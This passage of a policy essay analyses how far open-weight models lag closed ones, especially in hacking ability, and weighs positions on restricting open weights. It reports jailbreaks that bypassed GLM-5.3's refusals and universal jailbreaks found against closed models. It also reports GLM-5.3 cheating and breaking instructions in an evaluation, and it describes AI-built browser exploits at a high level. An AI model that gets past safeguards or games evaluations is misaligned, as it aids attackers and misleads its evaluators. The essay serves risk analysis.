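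New developers can replace those that stop. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses and has plenty of compute, so its release of Ergo weakens the assumption that open developers always have less compute than closed ones. Yet Ergo was almost six months behind, which suggests that compute is not enough, or that Amazon used only a little of its compute. Estimates based on past trends also cannot predict whether a leading developer will publish its best model.

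### Pauses and withheld models

Pilz and colleagues worried that if leading developers slowed down for safety, less cautious ones would catch up. Whether such a slowdown shortens the time defenders have depends on what the leaders delay.

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in February and releases it immediately. Others distil it, and an open model matches it in July. The measured lag is five months, and defenders have the same five months to prepare. If the developer instead withholds the model until June, nobody outside can distil it before then, so the open model arrives in October. The measured lag, counted from the public release, falls to four months, but defenders who heard about the model in February have eight months to prepare. Withholding would help less if open developers could match the model without distilling it.

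Claude Mythos is a real example. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training it in mid-February 2026, 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public. Of the open models Raschka names, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first to pass Fable 5 on his index, 148 days after that release. Counting from the assumed end of training, the lag was 262 days, or almost nine months instead of five. Only people who knew what Mythos could do, such as the companies with early access, could use the extra time.

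The measured lag also depends on which test is used. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 had outscored Fable 5 by 21 August, about ten weeks after Fable 5 came out, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their own work.

They considered whether open models might seem to catch up faster because longer safety testing delays closed releases more than open ones. They answered that such delays are not new, since 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. This shows that delays began before 2026, but it does not correct their catch-up times, which start from the releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1-preview and Opus 4.5. They give no training dates for those models.

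Unlike a delayed release, a pause in training makes the dangerous capability itself arrive later. If open developers carry on and can reach it independently, a two-month pause could shorten defenders' warning by up to two months. If they depend on distilling the paused developer's next model, they will also be delayed, and the lag may hardly change. When only one company pauses, the frontier will still advance if a closed rival is about to release something better.

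None of the estimates in this section isolates the effect of a pause. A pause of a few weeks would be very hard to detect, because two reasonable ways of measuring the same lag can differ by several months.

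## The lag in cyber capability and the time it gives defenders

An attacker who wants to break into a company's network needs a model that is good at hacking. A general capability index also counts skills that make no difference to the victim, such as solving mathematics problems. If open models were two months behind closed ones in hacking but eight months behind overall, defenders who relied on the general figure would think they had four times as long as they really did.

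Evaluators have measured the lag in hacking, or cyber capability, better than in any other dangerous skill. They can build a test network, let a model attack it safely, and check automatically whether the attack worked. AISI has also tracked this ability since 2023, so it can compare new open models with older closed ones.

### AISI's July 2026 study

The fullest public measurement of this lag is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

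AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and 25 suit a junior professional. Another 19 require three to ten years' experience, and the last eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

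At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, succeeded about as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had each model make ten attempts at attacking The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to plan and carry out the rest alone. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

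AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it has the skill but loses track of a long plan. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months is therefore too short for V4-Pro on this test, though the lag depends only on the best open model.

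AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have shortened since then, but AISI published only a range for those earlier models, and it overlaps with the new one. A month before the study came out, AISI's Andrew Strait put the lag at 5 to 7 months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

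The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed. At the short-task prices, an attacker can make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and may succeed through persistence.

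AISI did not optimize its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated their capability slightly. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so progress through the network does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

A larger uncertainty is whether open models will match the latest closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with earlier models, and AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps.

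### Tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI combined several benchmarks and found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which gives the same four-month lag as AISI's short tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older than GLM-5.2, so here the general lag would have overstated the time defenders had.

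ExploitBench, one of CAISI's benchmarks, tests whether a model can write programs that exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, an open model that had matched the best closed model from February, scored 21%. Mythos Preview, the best closed model from April, scored 57%.

AISI and CAISI then jointly assessed Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives no lag in months, but it places the model between GLM-5.2 and the closed frontier. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same evaluation. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

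Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target on ExploitBench, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The two institutes could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, so they called their results preliminary. The security company Irregular reported a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed successes on the hardest set of challenges.

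Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the new model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's own results, in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show that the lag can depend on the skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

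In Anthropic's comparison on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference this small could be due to chance. Mythos Preview came out in April and GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so the lag on this benchmark was between four and five months.

That was faster than most people had expected. Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, published that summer, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said Mythos's real strength was writing exploits and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that." He was talking about GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 came out soon afterwards.

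Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran these tests itself. But CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) points out. The six-to-seven-month lag on Epoch's cyber index, which Barry and Jaeho Lee published in October 2026, is also for GLM-5.3.

| Source | Open model | Test | Lag |
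|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench; simulated network attack | Not estimated |
| Kumari | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, against Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

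These estimates mostly measure different things. AISI's two estimates for the same model differ by almost three months, as much as the highest and lowest in the whole table. Epoch used a newer model and its own index, so its longer estimate is not evidence that the lag grew between July and October.

The estimates for GLM-5.3 are harder to reconcile. The model may be better at writing Chrome exploits than at the other skills in Epoch's index. Its scores may also overstate its ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, but also that it broke its instructions in a separate evaluation. The shorter estimate is safer for planning defences, because an attacker can choose whichever task the model does best.

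Open models may lag further behind in hacking than in other skills because closed developers block many requests for help with attacks, so a rival distilling their models would collect few examples to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explanation for Kimi K3's weak results, though nobody has tested it. GLM-5.2 is an exception, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 also shows that a developer can improve hacking ability directly, without waiting to copy it.

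### What defenders did after Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. If GLM-5.3 was the first similar model that anyone could download, these defenders had four to five months to find and fix flaws.

By 22 May, about 50 organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws, according to the commentary *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The model helped with 271 bugs in a single Firefox release, and Mozilla rated 180 of them as highly severe. One bug Mozilla fixed was 15 years old.

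Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the results partly to access to the model and partly to its engineers' improved methods for directing AI models and filtering out useless reports. A smaller software maker with the same access but fewer specialists might have achieved much less.

A fix protects people only once it is installed. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often test fixes first in case they crash something, and that many fixes require taking a system offline. Most attacks use known flaws the victim has not yet fixed. Papadatos told The Next Web that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

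During that delay, attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong with the software, then attack anyone who has not installed it. This used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes and another 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. The slowest Windows exploit took less than six hours. Anthropic's team concluded that one person could now work through a month of fixes in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*.

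Real attackers can be quick too. Digital Today cites two cases from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report in which attackers exploited newly disclosed flaws in software tools, one within 20 hours and the other within 10. A company that took a month to install a fix would have been exposed for almost all of that month.

### Epoch AI's October 2026 experiment

Four months after Anthropic's study, an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI published a report on whether it could exploit the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. The model compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available on each release date (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker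 read files on the user's computer.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. The team allowed the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. None of the companies providing GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work, which the team had described as a security exercise. The team ran the experiments offline and did not target real users.

The low price is only part of what the team spent. It wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with little money, but its Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, including building a realistic test environment. A real attacker might need less preparation, or might fail without it. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after the team spent about another $100,000. The team does not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed.

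The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder, and is an example of researchers using an open model to improve a product's security.

Mozilla had used its early access to Mythos Preview about as well as any defender could, yet an open model compromised every Firefox release the team tried that autumn. The early access still helped, because attackers with GLM-5.3 could no longer use the hundreds of flaws Mozilla had removed by then against people who had updated their browsers.

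A software maker can clear much of its backlog of old flaws before open models catch up, and a longer lag lets it clear more. But new fixes keep coming, and each can reveal a flaw to attackers before users receive the fix. Once open models can exploit fixes in a day or two, software makers have to deliver every fix faster than an attacker can use it, however long the lag was. The lag helps them prepare for that only if they use it to change how they release software.

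Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow. They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until an update is ready to ship, and move fixes from test versions into public releases sooner. They make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. According to Axios, the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards.

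The two-week delay lengthened the period between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 by roughly an eighth. Security partners with early access could use that time to check their own software, but most organisations had no access to the model, and many would have needed longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have made their restrictions permanent by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

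The extra work on safeguards also may not have achieved much. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests using simple methods that didn't require altering the weights. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Z.ai presents the release as a benefit to defenders. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. Many defenders had no access to Mythos Preview, so they got their first chance to look for flaws with a capable AI model when GLM-5.3 was released, at the same time as attackers.

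### The lag in biological capability

Much less is known about how far open models lag in abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators can use a computer to confirm that an exploit works, but they would need a real laboratory to confirm that dangerous biological instructions work, which would be dangerous.

AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. The result shows that GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards, but not whether it knew as much biology as a closed model released four months or a year earlier.

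## How each side read the narrower gap in 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 Seger told Time that people concerned with frontier safety would have to think much harder about regulating open models if the gap narrowed. Two months later DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, four months after OpenAI released the first closed one. AISI and the WeirdML team both found that the gap had been narrowing until about then, so R1 was the first test of how people would respond to a narrower gap.

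American legislators reacted with alarm, as they had to Meta's first LLaMA model, according to the guest essay in AI Frontiers. Its writer complained of repeated proposals in Congress to license only low-risk frontier models for open release and make it a crime to upload or even download others. But the writer also credited R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with reviving interest in open models among American companies and policymakers.

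In the November talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) recalled that he had at first expected DeepSeek's success to be brief. In December 2024, researchers who discussed frontier systems usually meant a few closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After DeepSeek released R1, a powerful new open model arrived every few weeks. Casper concluded that safety researchers needed different methods, because they had developed their existing ones with closed models in mind.

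By 2026 almost everyone in the debate accepted that open models were at most about a year behind closed ones, and most put the lag at six months or less, but they still disagreed about what to do.

### Restrict models that cross a danger threshold

The safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," Papadatos said, according to The Next Web. In his view, an open model can be more dangerous than a stronger closed one because anyone can use all its capabilities, so developers should keep dangerous capabilities out of open releases regardless of what closed models can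 do at the time.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees. His company used GLM-5.2 to respond to the July attack, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, arguing that attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals. Evidence from Firefox gives both some support. Mozilla used AI to remove hundreds of flaws from the browser, but Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI reported in October using GLM-5.3 to compromise all six versions they tried.

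SaferAI's comparison also makes closed models look somewhat better than they are. Some prompts, known as universal jailbreaks, get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, discovered hundreds of them when it tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI. Both companies can at least fix the weaknesses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a position close to Papadatos's in July 2026. American officials were reportedly considering banning businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated banning open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said a ban on business use would protect American AI companies from competition but would not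 stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei instead wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks the tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous.

This proposal does not rely on open models lagging behind closed ones. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, and he wants to stop large-scale distillation and keep advanced chips out of China. Both measures would probably lengthen the lag, since most of the leading open models are Chinese. But he wants them mainly to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining permanent military superiority, and he says that whether those governments publish their models' weights is irrelevant to that danger.

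He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while defences would take several years at best. Neither a six-month nor a twelve-month lag would be long enough. Anthropic has relied on a lag to defend against hacking, however. Fasano and colleagues explain that the company limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, because it expected other models to gain the same abilities eventually.

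Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If the developer may not publish it, the tests amount to a ban on that model. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed this in August. He wrote that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so readers could work out what Anthropic's support for harmless ones implied. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 the same month.

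The Next Web cited Anthropic's own argument against it. In June, the US government had restricted access to two of the company's models by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. It called the order disproportionate because other models, including GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The Next Web pointed out that supporters of open weights likewise argue that restricting one kind of model takes the capability away only from people who follow the rules.

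That objection is stronger against a ban than against Amodei's proposal, which would subject every sufficiently capable model to the same tests. But it would apply to his proposal too if some countries refused to take part. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because they threaten China too.

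Writing a rule that covers the right models is also hard. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so that model would not have brought Moonshot under the rules, even if it were dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense.

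### Build safeguards for models that will spread anyway

Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a policy research organisation, put the best open-weight models about 15% behind closed ones in performance and thought the gap might keep closing. The 15% is a difference in scores, so it does not show how many months defenders have to prepare.

The three want developers who publish weights to spend as much effort on safeguards as on the release. They also want power companies and nuclear facilities to strengthen their computer security, and companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more rigorously. This part of their plan resembles Toner's use of the adaptation buffer.

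They go further than Toner on release, proposing standards that become stricter as models become more capable, until only verified users can obtain some weights, and only for approved purposes. They compare this to restricted medical databases. A model released on those terms would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, so for the most capable systems their position is close to Papadatos's.

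Casper puts more weight on the benefits. He says it is hard to overstate how much open models help by spreading power and making safety research possible. He also describes harm that is already happening. The Internet Watch Foundation has found that people who make sexual images of children favour open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the results. A longer lag would not help these victims, since offenders already have models good enough to make these images.

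Casper acknowledges that current safeguards work poorly. The best defences added after a model's main training usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. One alternative is to publish some of a model's layers and keep the rest behind an API. Users can then adapt much of the model but cannot run it without the developer. Researchers still have to make this approach secure, efficient and attractive enough to compete with a full release.

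*Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an introduction for people who work on biosecurity policy, describes two methods that change what a model learns. In the first, a team removed material about biological dangers from training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did little better than chance on tests of hazardous knowledge, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computation. Even after the team fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of the removed material, they did much worse than an unfiltered model. But none of the team's defences stopped an attacker who combined fine-tuning with giving the model relevant documents.

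The second method adds more text about AI systems behaving well. In one experiment this reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Most of the benefit remained when researchers added the text only in the last tenth of initial training, so a developer could apply the method to a partly trained model. Both methods are at an early stage, and researchers have tested them only on fairly small models.

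The same introduction assumes a lag of about three months that is still narrowing. That length matches Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, but studies that tracked the lag over time have not established that it kept narrowing after January 2025. The recommendations don't depend on the lag, because safeguards that survive tampering would be useful whatever its length.

But safeguards help only if developers use them. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In the same article, Graham Webster of Stanford says China's AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel hope that voluntary standards will become binding, but that could take years. If the leading open developers leave out the safeguards in the meantime, protection will depend mostly on how well hospitals, power companies and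 governments prepare, and the length of the lag will matter again.

### Wait for a small disaster first

Alexander calls himself neutral on open-weight AI. He doubts it can last, but would rather wait for the problems to become obvious than campaign for a ban. He says the best open models have been about six months behind the best closed ones for several years and will probably stay there.

Six months is a reasonable estimate, but the lag has been less stable than he suggests. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and AISI found that the lag in hacking shortened from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. His view of misuse hardly depends on the figure. He uses it to argue that closed models could protect people from dangerous open ones, but his argument about criminals and terrorists relies on how he expects governments to behave.

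Alexander expects people to act only after a disaster, and he sees the companies that support open weights as powerful and sure they are right. He therefore thinks campaigning for early restrictions would fail and use up safety advocates' political influence. He would save that influence for dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late, such as an AI takeover, which he expects to come without warning. He doesn't count hacking among these dangers. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, he argues, but the government would act long before the internet collapsed.

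He finds biological attacks more frightening, but notes that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list killed no one. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. In his view, an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, and governments would panic and ban open-weight AI.

This works only if someone attempts an attack during the period between the twofold and the thousandfold increase. Alexander acknowledges that attempts are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be none. If attempts occur at random, averaging *r* a year, and the period lasts *T* years, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−*rT*). The rates and periods in the table are illustrative.

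| Average rate of attempts | Period of one year | Period of four months |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 39% | 15% |
| Two a year | 86% | 49% |

Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move the world from the first row of the table to the second. That would make a warning much more likely, but with a four-month period there would still be about an even chance of no warning. An attempt could also prompt a ban only if investigators recognised it as AI-assisted, and they might find no record of AI use if the attacker had run an open model at home.

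His other reply is that hacking alone will alarm people enough. Events in 2026 do not clearly support this. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's closed models, and later that month the industry was campaigning against restrictions on open ones. That is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a major attack using open weights. Officials do sometimes act before a disaster, though, as the American government did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic could obey by switching its models off, which no developer can do with weights people have already downloaded.

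Alexander's plan therefore works only if the first disaster happens while the best open model is still too weak to cause a much worse one. The ban would also have to stop Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open models, and he does not explain how an American government could do that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, made a stronger version of the claim that closed models could provide protection. In an exchange quoted in the February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he imagined a minor developer in 2028 publishing a model equivalent to a closed one from February 2027. By then, he thought, governments would have an "army of superintelligences" able to find and stop terrorists who used it.

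The essay's writer, who assumes a lag of 6 to 12 months, replies that closed models are not far enough ahead to provide such protection. Models may already be close to helping people make biological weapons, while the superintelligences do not exist. Using superintelligences for protection would also mean monitoring people who run open models all over the world, which no country could do alone and few AI leaders would openly support. Much of this disagreement is about the speed of progress. A one-year lag could mean a huge difference in ability if progress accelerates as rapidly as Kokotajlo expects, but a modest one otherwise.

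### Whether safety groups have stayed neutral

Alexander also says most AI safety organisations have "remained quietly neutral" about open weights, and that he knows of none whose campaigning centres on opposing them. He offers no count and admits he may have missed some.

SaferAI opposes open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, and researchers at the Centre for Future Generations want conditions on release. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy made keeping high-risk weights out of wide circulation one of its two main recommendations. Elmore's 2023 protest outside Meta's office specifically targeted the company's release of weights. EleutherAI, by contrast, supported openness.

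Alexander's claim is easier to defend if he means that few safety groups have campaigned for a ban on all open-weight models. These groups object to particular capabilities or want limits that depend on a model's risk, but that is still a policy on open weights, so "neutral" is misleading. Groups that say nothing are also hard to interpret. Alexander himself advises stating an honest prediction about open weights and taking no action, so a quiet organisation might be undecided or might be following the same strategy.

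### Keep the gap small to spread power

The guest writer for AI Frontiers considers the gap itself a problem because it makes people depend on a few companies for the best models, a situation the writer calls "digital feudalism". By then, developers had shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, a rough indication of the demand for models people can change.

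One of the writer's examples is gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released when its best closed models were more capable. OpenAI had delayed it for extra safety tests, but the Centre for Future Generations points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason it might keep its most capable future models closed.

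The writer also objects to laws that exempt models below a certain cost or amount of computation. SB 1047's threshold exempted every open model of 2024, but a similar rule starts to affect open developers as their models approach the threshold. They could then face liability for what strangers do with modified copies. A closed developer can comply more easily because it controls how people use its model. A rule written when open models were far behind can therefore keep them from catching up.

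The essay's evidence on risk is out of date. In August 2025 the writer could say that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages", but eight months later Mythos Preview made that claim hard to defend for hacking. The writer's proposal to allow open models by default can still stand, because it makes an exception for unacceptable risks. The writer would also accept requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision.

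Industry made its own case for openness after Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July 2026. In an open letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a group of 25 companies and organisations urged American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft had guided the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. He thought its purpose was to discourage the government from limiting open weights in the name of safety.

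The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. They accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They gave no figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in support that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", which implies open models with no lag.

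The lag argument is that if closed models come first, chosen defenders can use a better model than attackers have. The signatories' security argument is almost the reverse, because they want all defenders to have models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face's experience in July supports them, because its staff needed a capable model they could run themselves. But equal access protects people only if defenders can act on what the model finds as quickly as attackers can.

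Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control over their own systems. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His argument is stronger on biology, because the signatories did not explain how access to a model would shorten the years it takes to produce and distribute a vaccine.

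Open weights can also strengthen people who are already powerful. According to the February 2026 essay, China, Russia and other authoritarian governments use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. A small gap may still leave the public dependent on a handful of developers. The writer in AI Frontiers concedes that only a few rich companies may be able to train frontier models, and that these companies may eventually stop sharing them.

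### What the companies stand to gain

A company's business often predicts its view of open weights, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model people want to run. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public when the letter appeared. Cheap open alternatives could reduce their profits just as investors were valuing them.

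Critics of the closed developers, including the White House adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Within days OpenAI had signed the letter in favour of open weights, while Anthropic had not. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art.

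OpenAI's statements are consistent if it supports most open releases but wants to restrict the most dangerous ones. A spokesperson said the company supported open models within a national framework. OpenAI had not explained how that framework would work, so its signature is poor evidence of which models it would allow.

Amodei opposed a ban that would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals from the American market, so his statement is harder to dismiss as self-interested. But his proposals on chips and distillation would weaken the same rivals. Nvidia also benefits from arguing that open models help defenders. None of this shows whether their claims are true. AISI has no models to sell, so its measurements of hacking ability are more useful here than either company's assurances.

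Some people without an obvious commercial stake also want to keep access to the Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing them would be a "big problem for doing research".

### Halt frontier training for everyone

Before R1 appeared, MIRI and PauseAI had already called for a halt to frontier training. A shorter lag makes a halt harder to carry out, but it doesn't weaken their reasons for wanting one, since they object to closed models too.

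Open models have already passed GPT-4, the level at which PauseAI wanted training to stop. Kimi K2.5 did so with much less computation than GPT-4, so a limit based on GPT-4's computation would have allowed it. A halt could prevent more capable models, but it could not remove Kimi K2.5. Negotiations over a halt would also have to include more companies than in 2023, because more are now within a few months of the frontier.

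A supporter of a halt could answer that if much of open developers' progress comes from distilling closed models, stopping the closed developers would slow the open ones too. But MIRI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling steeply every year. If even part of that improvement continued without new frontier models to copy, a limit on computation would have to keep falling.

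The February 2026 essay argues that safety measures inside closed companies would not solve this problem either, because even if Anthropic could reliably control its own systems, open models would spread to people who take no such precautions. Its writer does not call for a halt and opposes regulating open-source AI for now, but wants people to look for alternatives before the risks become extreme.

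Groups that want a halt would end both open and closed release at the frontier. Alexander writes that the few safety groups whose proposals are incompatible with open weights present the conflict as collateral damage rather than a goal.

### What American rules cover

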